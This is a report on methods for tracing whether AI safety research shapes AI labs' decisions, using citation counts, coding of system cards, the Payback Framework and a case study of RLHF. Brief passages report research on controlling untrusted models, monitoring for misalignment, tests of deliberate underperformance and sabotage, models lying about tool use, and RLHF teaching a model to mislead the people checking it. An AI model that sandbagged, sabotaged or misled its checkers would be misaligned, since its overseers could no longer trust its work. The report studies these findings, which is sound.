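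*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from a language model, the team classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Across all the generative AI papers, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22. For safety research, the team compared total citations, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more than any of the universities.

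These figures measure how often other researchers cite a paper, so they don't show whether labs act on it. Strauss and colleagues point out that academics often establish the concepts that companies later refine. If a lab builds on a university's idea and publishes a popular paper, the lab's paper may collect most of the citations. Gaps in the data can also change the totals substantially. The dataset lacks the full record of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, while OpenAI's recorded total for all its generative AI research was 17,709. The team also left out system cards, where a lab is most likely to mention that it used somebody's work.

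*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by approach. About 39 per cent were on better ways to train models from human feedback, and 24 per cent were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts do. None was on controlling untrusted AIs, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has aims its developers did not intend. Academics and non-profits had begun to explore that approach.

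A gap like this could serve as a baseline. If labs later adopt an approach they had published nothing about, outside research is a plausible source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was monitoring all of the model's internal work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, which is a control technique in this sense. But the labs may have been working on control all along without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may leave safety research unpublished to keep a commercial advantage, to protect national security, or because nobody wants to write it up.

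*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated the share of three labs' publications that was safety research by having a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The estimated share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. The author concedes that blog posts and entries in an index of papers are not comparable units, and that Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams were publishing more. Even a perfect count would be weak evidence of influence, since a lab might publish less safety research because its researchers are busy applying it.

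### What the documents cover and leave out

Four kinds of public document are worth searching. System cards are the most detailed, because labs use them to report tests one by one and often explain how a result affected the release. An investigator can date a change in what a lab tests for by comparing versions of its frontier safety policy. Labs' researchers also write alignment blogs, where they describe experiments much as they would in a paper, usually with references. Some labs publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and use them in training. A research finding could easily shape such a rule, but the published rule would be written as an instruction to the model, so an investigator might have to recognise the finding from the wording alone.

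The people who approve a release may read a different document from the one the lab publishes. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report. The internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leaders' decision. Outsiders can't check whether the two versions draw on the same research.

The biggest gap in these documents is how models are trained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and about one of them is a general account of how the company made the model. Anthropic lists broad types of data, such as public web pages and text generated by other models, and mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" without naming a method. A later chapter covers problems that staff found in the training data and tasks. Even so, the team in case C, which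 dropped a plan to reward harmless-looking reasoning, could have worked on this model without any sign of it in the card.

Other developers are no more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newest edition of an index that scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose, found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use models after release and with what effects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 and shared nothing about their data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell only to other businesses earned about five times as many points for disclosing model inputs, such as data and compute, as the nine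 with consumer products.

The scores also depend partly on who assembled the evidence. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that submitted reports on themselves. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

An investigator who finds ten traces of a paper in OpenAI's documents and none in xAI's may have measured only how much each company discloses. Comparing one lab with itself a year earlier has much the same problem if the lab has become more or less open since then.

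### Coding one system card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026. It makes a good worked example because it ends with a list of 13 references and also names a lot of research that is not on the list. For each work, a coder can record who produced it, whether it is on the list, and whether OpenAI reported a result from it, borrowed a method from it or used it to set a threshold.

Six of the 13 references are to OpenAI's own work, including GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in models, and HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Two more are papers that OpenAI staff wrote with outsiders. The remaining five are all outside benchmarks, so counting all 13 references as evidence of outside influence would overstate it by a factor of 2.6.

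| Work | Produced by | On the list? | What OpenAI did with it | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench | Outsiders | Yes | Adapted 108 of its questions about laboratory protocols | Formal, used |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | Yes | Reported scores | Formal, used |
| Two posts about health products | OpenAI | Yes | Supported an introductory remark | Token |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | Outsiders | Yes | Included it in a larger test, without separate results | Token at first sight |
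| Virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Outsiders | No | Took a danger threshold from its preprint | Hidden |
| ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark | Outsiders | No | Reported scores and built a new test from it | Hidden |
| "Li et al. (2025)" | Outsiders | No | Adapted its test for deliberate underperformance | Hidden |

Some of these codes are debatable. The Berkeley benchmark looks like a token citation because OpenAI reported results only for other parts of the larger test. But OpenAI also wrote that those results were closely correlated with the full suite, so somebody must have run the rest. The benchmark also appears in a later chapter, without a reference, as one of the targets in a test of whether Astra can train smaller models, so a coder who stopped at the first mention would get the code wrong. The paper by Li and colleagues is also hard to code, because the text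 gives a name and a year but the reference list has no matching entry. Coding it as hidden makes sense if the aim is to learn what a program reading reference lists would miss.

A formal reference can also credit the wrong people. Where OpenAI mentions the benchmark MMLU-Pro, it cites the paper on MMLU, an older benchmark that a different team later extended to create MMLU-Pro.

The hidden citations matter more than the formal ones for the card's main conclusions. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. Astra passed the danger threshold on three of them, but OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. The best evidence for classing the model as dangerous therefore came from the remaining one, SecureBio's test, whose preprint is missing from the card's reference list. The preprint gave the scores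 of 36 expert virologists, from which OpenAI derived a threshold of 31 per cent, and Astra scored 56 per cent. Astra fell short only on the test adapted from LAB-Bench, which is on the list, scoring 41 per cent against a threshold of 54.

Neither test necessarily made a difference. OpenAI concluded that it should "keep High safeguards in place", which suggests it would have had them anyway.

The mismatch is clearer in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached its Critical level of hacking ability. The company based this judgment partly on its own experts' tests and partly on four public benchmarks (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro and SRE-Bench), none of which is on the reference list. OpenAI also found a fault in SEC-bench Pro's grading software, improved the software and told the maintainer. This is much better evidence of use than a reference, since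 a company is unlikely to repair a benchmark just for appearances.

Coders should also keep a copy of each version of a card. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later, it added a note on what the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of its virology evaluations. Anyone who coded the card on the day of release would have missed that contribution.

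### Searching for named artefacts

An investigator can also search these documents for the names of things researchers have made, such as datasets, benchmarks, tools and document formats. For example, searching for "ExploitGym" finds documents where a lab reports using it, even if they don't cite the paper.

It also makes labs easier to compare. The September 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have several tests in common, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the sabotage test SHADE-Arena and the general-knowledge test Humanity's Last Exam. Both companies also report HealthBench, which OpenAI made, so it counts as outside work only for Anthropic. Searching successive cards would show when each lab started and stopped using a test. OpenAI, for example, stopped using the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench because its models had become too good at it.

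Searches can miss an artefact because labs refer to it by different names. OpenAI writes "ShadeArena" without a hyphen, and its heading for SecureBio's test is "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology", whereas Anthropic uses the abbreviation VCT. An artefact may also appear in a card because a third party chose it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra with a version of Petri, a tool that Anthropic developed for auditing models, so Petri appears in OpenAI's card even though OpenAI may have had no say in the choice.

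The example of WildChat shows that a trace can reveal a lot about how a lab used research but little about the lab's decisions. WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which outside researchers collected by giving people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use the dataset in place of the private conversations that labs hold. They sampled about 100,000 of the conversations and had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply. A language model then graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

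The WildChat estimates were typically within a factor of three or four of the real rates, although the conversations were two to three years old. Errors were about 37 times larger for six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tool use. WildChat contains little agent work.

This is clear evidence of uptake, because researchers at a lab spent time on an outside dataset and reported in detail what it was good for. But they were testing WildChat on behalf of outside evaluators, and OpenAI has little need for a substitute for data it already owns. When the company wanted to predict how Astra would behave among its own staff, it used 54,218 of their past coding tasks. An investigator should therefore record what a lab was doing with an artefact as well as that the lab mentioned it. Any larger influence the dataset has will probably be on the groups that test labs' models from outside.

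Other researchers have used WildChat to build benchmarks such as WildBench and WildGuard, so an investigator has to decide in advance whether a lab that uses WildGuard counts as having used WildChat. If indirect use always counts, a few old, general datasets will get credit for almost everything.

Document formats can spread much further than any single dataset. Researchers proposed the model card, a short, standard description of an AI model. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 74,970 model repositories as they stood in October 2022 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found cards in 32,111 of them, and those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Only 14.4 per cent of the cards had a citation section, so a search for references to the original proposal would probably have missed most of its influence.

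Many of those developers may never have heard of the proposal, however. Hugging Face had its own guidelines for model cards, so one company's decision may explain thousands of apparent adoptions. About 74 per cent of the cards described training, but only 17 per cent had a section on limitations and 15 per cent on evaluation. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 appeared to have got it automatically from the software that built the model. A format can spread without the careful thinking its inventors hoped to encourage, and a benchmark could likewise stay in system cards mainly because the previous card had it.

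This method's main bias is towards research that produces something with a name. Labs may mention a benchmark in every system card for years, while research showing why a certain training reward is dangerous may leave no trace, even if every lab takes the advice. A funder who ranked projects by these traces would therefore favour benchmarks.

### Correcting a citation count

If an investigator can estimate how often labs cite papers they did not use, and how often they use papers they do not cite, a simple formula corrects for both. Let *C* be the number of outside papers that a card cites, *p* the share of those that the lab truly used, and *r* the share of all the outside papers it used that the card cites. The number of papers used, *N*, is then

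*N* = *C* × *p* / *r*

Suppose a card cites 40 outside papers and the lab used only 20 of them. If labs cite 40 per cent of the papers they use, those 20 are 40 per cent of the total, so the lab used 50 (20 / 0.4). The card therefore has 20 token citations and leaves out 30 papers that the lab used.

The answer depends heavily on the two assumed rates. For the same 40 citations, it comes out as follows:

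| Share of cited papers truly used (*p*) | 20% of used papers cited (*r*) | 40% cited | 80% cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 75% | 150 | 75 | 37.5 |

The highest figure is twelve times the lowest. Because *r* is in the denominator, overestimating it distorts the result more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true rate is 30 per cent instead of 40, the lab used about 67 papers, or 17 more than the estimate. If it is 50 per cent, the lab used 40, or 10 fewer.

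The Astra card gives a rough idea of *r*. OpenAI listed five outside works and drew on at least nine others without listing them: the virology test, the four hacking benchmarks, the paper by Li and colleagues, and three more benchmarks. Even if it used all five listed works, it formally cited at most 5 of 14, or 36 per cent. The real rate is probably lower, because the 14 exclude research that staff used but never mentioned. This is only one card, and nearly all of these works are benchmarks, which labs have to name to report a score. Papers that supplied an idea or a warning are probably cited less often.

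A better estimate of *r* requires a second source. Suppose staff name 25 outside papers that they used, and the card cites 10 of them. The estimate of *r* is then 40 per cent, but with so few papers the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 59 per cent. Across that interval, if *p* is exactly one half, the lab used between 34 and 96 papers. Staff may also be more likely to remember a paper if it appeared in the card, which would make the estimate of *r* too high and the estimate of *N* too low.

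Disclosure also limits this approach, because a paper can appear in a card only if the lab describes the work it used the paper for. In the formula, *r* is therefore the share of uses that fall within work the lab describes, multiplied by the share of those uses for which it gives a citation. A lab that describes half of the relevant work and cites 80 per cent of what it used there has an *r* of 40 per cent. If a year later it uses the same 50 papers and cites the same share of what it used in the work it describes, but describes only a quarter of the relevant work, *r* falls to 20 per cent and the number of citations falls from 40 to 20. An investigator who assumed that *r* had stayed the same would wrongly conclude that the lab's use of outside research had halved.

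The described share may be close to zero for training decisions. If a lab discloses nothing, as in case C, both *C* and *r* are zero and the formula gives 0/0. A reader then cannot tell from the lab's documents whether it used fifty papers or none.

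## The Payback Framework and other ways of following research from start to use

An evaluator can also start from a research project and follow it forwards, asking who wanted it, who heard about the results and what they did next. Health researchers usually do this with the Payback Framework, which the health economists Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney published in 1996. They developed it with the UK's Department of Health to assess research funded by the department and the National Health Service.

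### Seven stages and two interfaces

The framework divides a project's life into seven stages, numbered 0 to 6. The right-hand column below lists the AI safety equivalent of each stage.

| Stage | In health research | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Topic identification | Somebody recognises a question worth studying | A researcher worries that models will learn to hide their intentions |
| 1. Inputs | Money, staff and expertise | Salaries, computing time and access to a model |
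| 2. Research process | The trial or review | The experiments |
| 3. Primary outputs | Papers and reports | A paper, a benchmark or some code |
| 4. Secondary outputs | Clinical guidelines, government policies and new products | A new rule in a frontier safety policy, or a training method ready for use in products |
| 5. Adoption | Doctors and the public change what they do | Engineers use the method on a model the lab releases |
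| 6. Final outcomes | Better health | Less harm from AI |

Researchers and potential users meet at two interfaces. At Interface A, between stages 0 and 1, they specify and select projects. At Interface B, between stages 3 and 4, the results reach people who could act on them. An evaluator asks how much contact took place at each interface. The stages need not happen in order. A doctor may read a paper and change her practice before any guideline mentions it, and experience with a treatment may prompt new research. Raftery, Hanney and colleagues (2016) say in *Models and applications for measuring the impact of health research* that the stages are meant to organise an assessment and do not necessarily describe how impact arises.

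The framework also includes a "stock or reservoir of knowledge" alongside the stages. The evaluator records what people already knew when the funder commissioned the project, and what other work was under way in the field. This part of the framework is the most relevant to the counterfactual difference, because it gives some idea of what would have happened without the project.

The framework then sorts the benefits into five categories:

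1. Knowledge, such as papers, books and conference talks.
2. Benefits to future research, such as trained researchers and better-chosen questions.
3. Benefits from informing policy and product development.
4. Benefits to health and the health system, including lower costs and fairer access.
5. Broader economic benefits, such as sales of a new product or fewer working days lost to illness.

Despite its name, the framework does not measure any of this in money. *The 'Payback Framework' explained* (Donovan and Hanney, 2011) describes it as a common structure that leads evaluators to collect the same kinds of information about every project, so that they can compare projects.

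In the three imagined cases, the framework would improve on a citation count, but only if the lab gives the evaluator access. In case A, an evaluator who asked what other work was under way when the paper appeared might learn of the lab's scheduled test, and so find that the paper brought the fix forward by only two months. In case B, dating the stages would show that the leaders decided before the paper reached anyone involved. In case C, the paper's authors probably never hear that a lab used their work, so an evaluator who starts by interviewing them would record the paper as reaching only stage 3.

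### What evaluators have found with it

The Payback Framework is the most widely used method of its kind. Of the 110 applied studies in Raftery and colleagues' review, 27 drew on it substantially or in part. The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme, which funds trials and reviews of treatments for the National Health Service, paid for that review. The programme's own evaluation is among the best-known uses of the framework.

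For that evaluation, reported in *Assessing the impact of England's National Health Service R&D Health Technology Assessment* (2009), Green, Raftery and colleagues surveyed the lead investigators of 204 projects from 1993 to 2003. Of the 133 who replied, 73 per cent claimed that their project had affected policy and 42 per cent that it had changed behaviour, for example among doctors. The team also did detailed case studies of 16 projects, chosen at random according to Greenhalgh and colleagues, and these confirmed the survey's findings.

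The 73 per cent is based on investigators' own accounts and leaves out the 71 who did not reply. If none of their projects had affected policy, the figure for all projects would be 48 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 82 per cent. The 73 per cent also combines different kinds of project. Investigators claimed an effect on policy for 46 of 48 reports written for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to offer, and for about 60 per cent of the other projects. The NICE reports had produced fewer publications than average, so a ranking by papers would have put the most influential group near the bottom.

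The NICE reports had a user ready to receive them. Raftery and colleagues found the same pattern internationally. Programmes did best when a funder had assessed users' needs beforehand, when researchers and users were in frequent contact, or when an organisation was in place to receive the results. A lab's own safety team has all of these advantages, so an evaluator should expect high uptake of its work and hesitate to conclude from that that its research is better than an outside group's.

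The share of projects claimed to have had an effect varies widely between programmes. In *The impact on healthcare, policy and practice from 36 multi-project research programmes*, Hanney, Greenhalgh and colleagues put the typical share of projects with an effect on policy at 35 per cent, but the share ranged from 5 to 100 per cent across programmes. The typical share was 32 per cent for clinical practice and 27 per cent for health or health services. Fewer assessments covered the later stages. Of the 36 assessments, 31 reported on policy, 17 on practice and 12 on benefits to patients or the health system.

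Asking only whether research had an impact can also obscure how much it mattered. In Austria, evaluators judged that 97 per cent of one programme's reports had some effect on decisions about which treatments to pay for, but the decisions fully matched the recommendations in only 45 per cent of cases. By the first measure, a paper recommending five safeguards would count as a success even if a lab adopted only the cheapest one.

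Much AI safety research aims to stop a lab from doing something, and the record of such research in medicine is discouraging. Raftery and colleagues searched for randomised trials that had played a major role in stopping the use of a new technology and found "very few instances". Their two candidates were trials of water softeners for eczema and maggots for wounds. Neither trial showed that the technology improved on existing treatment, and the health service seems to have made little use of either technology afterwards, although nobody has formally evaluated why.

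This may reflect what evaluators study more than what trials achieve. Most of the literature the reviewers found was about withdrawing old treatments, and almost none of it was about whether trials prevent new ones from spreading. An evaluator also has nothing to count at stage 5 when a treatment never spreads, and the same is true of case C. To credit the trial, someone has to show that doctors would otherwise have adopted the treatment.

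### Tracing backwards from an outcome

The alternative is to start with a known outcome, such as a new weapon or surgical technique, and look for the research behind it. Three American studies from the 1960s and 1970s did this and reached very different conclusions about the value of basic research.

The Department of Defense started Project Hindsight in 1965 to learn which of its research had proved useful. Teams of specialists compared 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment with their predecessors. They listed the new science and technology in each later system and traced it back to "events", each a novel idea and the work that first tested it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) reports 710 events. More than 85 per cent of the new knowledge came from work the department had funded, and 61 per cent of the events were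 aimed at a specific weapon system. The project attributed only about 0.3 per cent of events to undirected research, done to extend knowledge in general.

That last figure was likely to be low because the teams counted only contributions that were made after the Second World War and that the predecessor had lacked. Yet the project's own data showed that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a system, while some undirected research took 20 or more. If a missile depended on 50 directed discoveries that were nine years old and 50 undirected ones that were 30 years old, an evaluator who looked back only 20 years would find the first 50 and conclude that undirected research contributed nothing.

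The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored a rival study, TRACES (*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, 1968). Its researchers traced the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, without a cut-off date. They classed about 70 per cent of the key events as research done without a practical mission.

IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) argues that the time window does not explain the whole difference between Hindsight and TRACES. The two studies also covered different kinds of innovation and classified research differently, and the TRACES cases seem almost chosen to show science leading to technology. The article predicts that repeating Hindsight 50 years later, with the same 20-year window, would give much the same result, and argues that basic science matters little to engineering-intensive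 systems once the first version exists.

Each sponsor also got findings that suited it, and Hindsight's wording was negotiated. According to an account quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, a draft called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small". After officials responsible for basic research expressed concern, the released version said instead that contributions were greatest when the effort was oriented.

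Hindsight's comparison with a predecessor would undercount lasting safety techniques at an AI lab. An evaluator who lists only what is new in this year's model will leave out every safety technique that last year's model already used. A method that a lab adopts permanently would therefore count only once, however much later models depended on it.

### A study nobody could repeat

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical researchers, doubted that lessons from weapons research applied to medicine. For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. With the help of consultants, they identified 137 bodies of knowledge that those advances required, examined about 4,000 articles and selected 529 as "key". They classed 62 per cent of the key articles as basic research,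 and 41 per cent had no clinical aim at the time they were written.

Supporters of basic research cited these figures for decades. Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They chose the advances by polling doctors, nurses and other staff in three rounds, but could not then identify the "essential" knowledge behind each advance because they found no rule for where to stop.

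It is hard to decide which research to count as essential to an advance. For example, doctors had known for some time about giving steroids before birth to help a premature baby's lungs mature, but they adopted the treatment widely only after researchers combined the results of several earlier trials. The statistical method for combining trials was therefore essential to the advance. If statistics counts, so might engineering and any other field that contributed a tool. Comroe and Dripps used their own judgement to decide what counted, and their reviewers judged differently. Comroe and Dripps picked an average of 6.7 key articles per topic, while the reviewers picked 8.4.

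Grant and colleagues gave up on repeating the study and replaced expert judgement with a rule. They gathered recent papers on five of the advances, collected everything those papers cited, kept the 5 per cent cited most often, and repeated the process until they had four generations of papers. Between 2 and 21 per cent of the research identified this way was basic, depending on the advance.

The new figures don't refute the old one, because the field and the method of deciding which papers were basic were both different. Comroe and Dripps had counted as basic any study aimed at explaining the mechanism behind its observations, even if the study concerned a disease. Following the most-cited papers also introduces the problems of citation counts. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their own results. Their stronger finding was that other people could not carry out the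 procedure that produced the 62 per cent figure.

### How the direction changes the answer

Forward and backward tracing estimate different quantities. Suppose researchers publish 200 safety papers in a year and labs make 20 important safety decisions. Ten of those decisions each depend on a different one of the papers. An evaluator who traces forwards from the papers finds that 5 per cent of them affected a decision. If she traces backwards from the decisions, she finds that 50 per cent of them depended on a paper. A funder deciding whether to pay for more papers needs the first figure, and someone who wants to know whether labs take research into account needs the second.

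Backward tracing is less useful to a funder when it starts only from successful outcomes, because the sample leaves out research that led nowhere. Forward tracing includes the failures, but it can give a project too much credit, because the evaluator learns a lot about that project and little about what else affected the decision.

Raftery and colleagues observe that in health research, studies that start from research often report more influence on policy than studies that start from policy. One explanation they offer is that a researcher who cares about her project may remember whom she told about it better than a busy official remembers what persuaded him. An evaluator at a lab could study the same decisions from both directions and look closely at those where the results differ.

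Starting from an outcome also tends to show how many contributions it needed. Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* attributed the improvement in weapons mostly to many innovations acting together. Only a tenth of these innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system. Adding up the counterfactual difference made by each innovation like these would count the same improvement many times.

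### What the 17 years measure

People often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach patients. One source of the number is a 2008 study of British research on heart disease, in which Buxton and others measured the average time between a paper's publication and its citation in a British clinical guideline. Grant and colleagues also found about 17 years for newborn care. The same approach gave 15 years for British cancer research and 13 for Canadian research on heart disease.

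These figures describe the age of the papers that guidelines cite. A guideline that cites papers published 2, 5 and 44 years earlier has an average lag of 17 years, even if its writers changed their advice because of the newest one. The average also leaves out research that no guideline cited, and any delay between a guideline's publication and a change in what doctors do. Buxton and colleagues used this average as a stand-in for the time between paying for research and seeing better health, which nobody had measured directly.

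The lag between research and benefit strongly affects estimates of financial return. If £1 of research produces £4.33 of benefit after 17 years, the return is about 9 per cent a year. If the same benefit takes ten years, the return is nearly 16 per cent, and if it takes 40 years, the return is under 4 per cent. Two Australian valuations assumed 40 years, for reasons that Raftery and colleagues found unclear.

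Labs release new models every few months, so AI research probably reaches products much faster than medical research reaches patients. Evaluators still have to choose how long after publication to measure a paper's effects. An evaluation after one year would favour benchmarks, which a lab can run immediately, over ideas that need several years of engineering.

### Credit, cost and judgement

Evaluators usually apply the Payback Framework to one project at a time, but influence often comes from a whole body of work, as it did for the British psychologists. They call the mistake of crediting a single project with that influence the "project fallacy". Evaluators of research funded by the charity Asthma UK began some case studies with a single project and then widened them to the whole line of work. The wider account is more accurate, but the funder can no longer see from it what a particular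 grant achieved.

Another limit is the amount of work each case study takes. An evaluator interviews researchers, analyses documents and checks the claimed effects, which is why Green and colleagues did 16 case studies instead of 204. A European Commission evaluation saved work by relying mainly on published documents, but Greenhalgh and colleagues say that nobody knows how much such shortcuts distort the results. At an AI lab, they would distort the results badly because published documents contain so little about training.

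Some evaluators go further than Buxton and Hanney's framework and put a monetary value on the benefits. They estimate how many years of healthy life new treatments have added, multiply by a value per year, subtract the cost of treatment, and credit a share of the remainder to the research. The result usually depends heavily on that share. An Australian study that predates the 2008 valuation used the same share, one half, and concluded that each dollar spent on research had returned $2.40. Other researchers have put the share anywhere from 25 to 67 per cent. If the benefits scale with the share, that range implies a return of between $1.20 and about $3.20 per dollar.

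Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by starting from particular treatments instead of a nation's total health gains. An American study of 28 large trials on strokes and other neurological disorders estimated a return of 46 per cent a year. But its evaluators found adequate data for only eight of the trials, and they assumed that every change in a treatment's use after a trial was due to that trial.

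Even a careful estimate can depend heavily on one input. The British study of heart disease reported a total return of 39 per cent a year, with 9 percentage points from health gains and 30 from an estimate of how research benefits the wider economy. The evaluators decided how much of the health gain to credit to British research by using the share of papers in the guidelines that had a British corresponding author, 17 per cent. That assumes guideline writers cite what they use, which Distel and colleagues' work on diabetes guidelines gives good reason to doubt.

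This problem would be worse for anyone estimating the monetary value of AI safety research. Health economists can observe how long people live, but the main benefit many safety researchers hope for is preventing a catastrophe, which can't be observed in the same way. An evaluator would have to guess the size of that benefit as well as the share to credit to research.

### Learning from human feedback, stage by stage

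Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of the framework because it is probably the clearest case of a technique from alignment researchers reaching a widely used product. The technique trains one model to predict which outputs people prefer, then trains another to produce outputs that the first scores highly.

*Topic and existing knowledge.* Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2017, had been writing since about 2015 about training AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. He later recalled that many researchers thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. The basic method already existed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that they followed the same approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which had applied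 it to much simpler tasks.

*Research and primary output.* The 2017 team came from OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which was better. A neural network learned to assign each clip a score *r* such that

*P*(person prefers A to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the network predicts that a person will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good one. The comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time.

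*Secondary outputs.* Over the next five years, OpenAI staff turned this into a way of training language models. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to produce summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported on InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

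*Adoption.* OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection. Other labs soon released chatbots trained in similar ways. ChatGPT came out about five and a half years after the 2017 paper.

An evaluator who followed the paper for only two years would have found more papers but no product. She could also have got the date of adoption wrong. In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for its customers, and explained the reinforcement learning method in the same announcement. It later disclosed that the versions customers used for most of that year were trained to imitate good answers, without reinforcement learning.

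Tracing backwards from ChatGPT makes the 2017 paper on human feedback seem less important. The product also depended on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in the same month as that paper, and on huge amounts of text, faster chips and a free website that anyone could use. Like the weapons studied in Project Hindsight, ChatGPT improved on its predecessors because many innovations worked together.

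### Would it have arrived anyway?

Christiano took up this question in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), responding to people in the safety community who thought work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had done harm by making AI more profitable. He argued that RLHF had so far had little effect on companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would have developed it.

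Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback had been important to ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had drawn a lot of money and competition into AI. Christiano replied that a ChatGPT trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

They were partly discussing different counterfactuals. In one, the 2017 paper doesn't exist, and somebody else might have developed the technique a year or two later. In the other, OpenAI launched ChatGPT without the technique. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues suggests that the delay in the first case would have been fairly short. Customers found the InstructGPT models that learned by imitation useful, which supports Christiano's view of the second case. But those models were tools for developers, so they do not show that a chatbot trained the same way would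 have become as popular as ChatGPT.

The technique's adoption by several labs is weaker evidence of inevitability than it looks. When the 2017 paper came out, DeepMind employed three of its six authors, and two of the others, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic. Because the three labs drew on the same group of people, an evaluator would be wrong to count them as independent discoverers.

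### Did it make AI safer?

Christiano never expected human feedback to be enough by itself. In his essay he pointed out that people may be unable to judge the consequences of a capable system's actions, and that a system might behave well until it could do serious harm. He valued the work mainly as a first step, because more ambitious methods also involve learning from expensive human judgements, and researchers could hardly study the problems with those methods before the simple version worked. He also argued that holding the technique back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been more sudden when they noticed.

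Critics doubt that the first step was in the right direction. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) argues that some of the technique's flaws cannot be fixed within it. One is that people make mistakes a model can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving people a few minutes to check a model's answers. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that its answers were right, and they accepted wrong answers more often.

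This is direct evidence that the technique can make a model's mistakes harder to spot. Whether the research reduced risk overall also depends on what labs would have used instead, and a model that imitates people can mislead them too. If the technique would have arrived a year later anyway, the 2017 paper accounts for only about a year's worth of the benefits and harms.

In the Payback Framework, Christiano's defence falls mostly in category 2 (benefits to future research), while Habryka's objection concerns categories 3 and 5 (product development and the wider economy). But the framework's five categories cover only benefits. An evaluator using the standard form would therefore record the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT as a broader economic benefit of the 2017 paper, although it is the main harm critics attribute to the paper.

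## Impact case studies

An impact case study is a short narrative in which a research organisation claims, with evidence, that its work changed something outside academia. The main difference from a Payback case study is that a university writes it about its own research, chooses one of its best examples, and submits it to a panel for a score. Payback case studies are written by an evaluator, who may choose projects at random, so some of the projects will turn out to have changed nothing.

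The largest collection comes from the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which first required these case studies in 2014.

### How the REF scores a case

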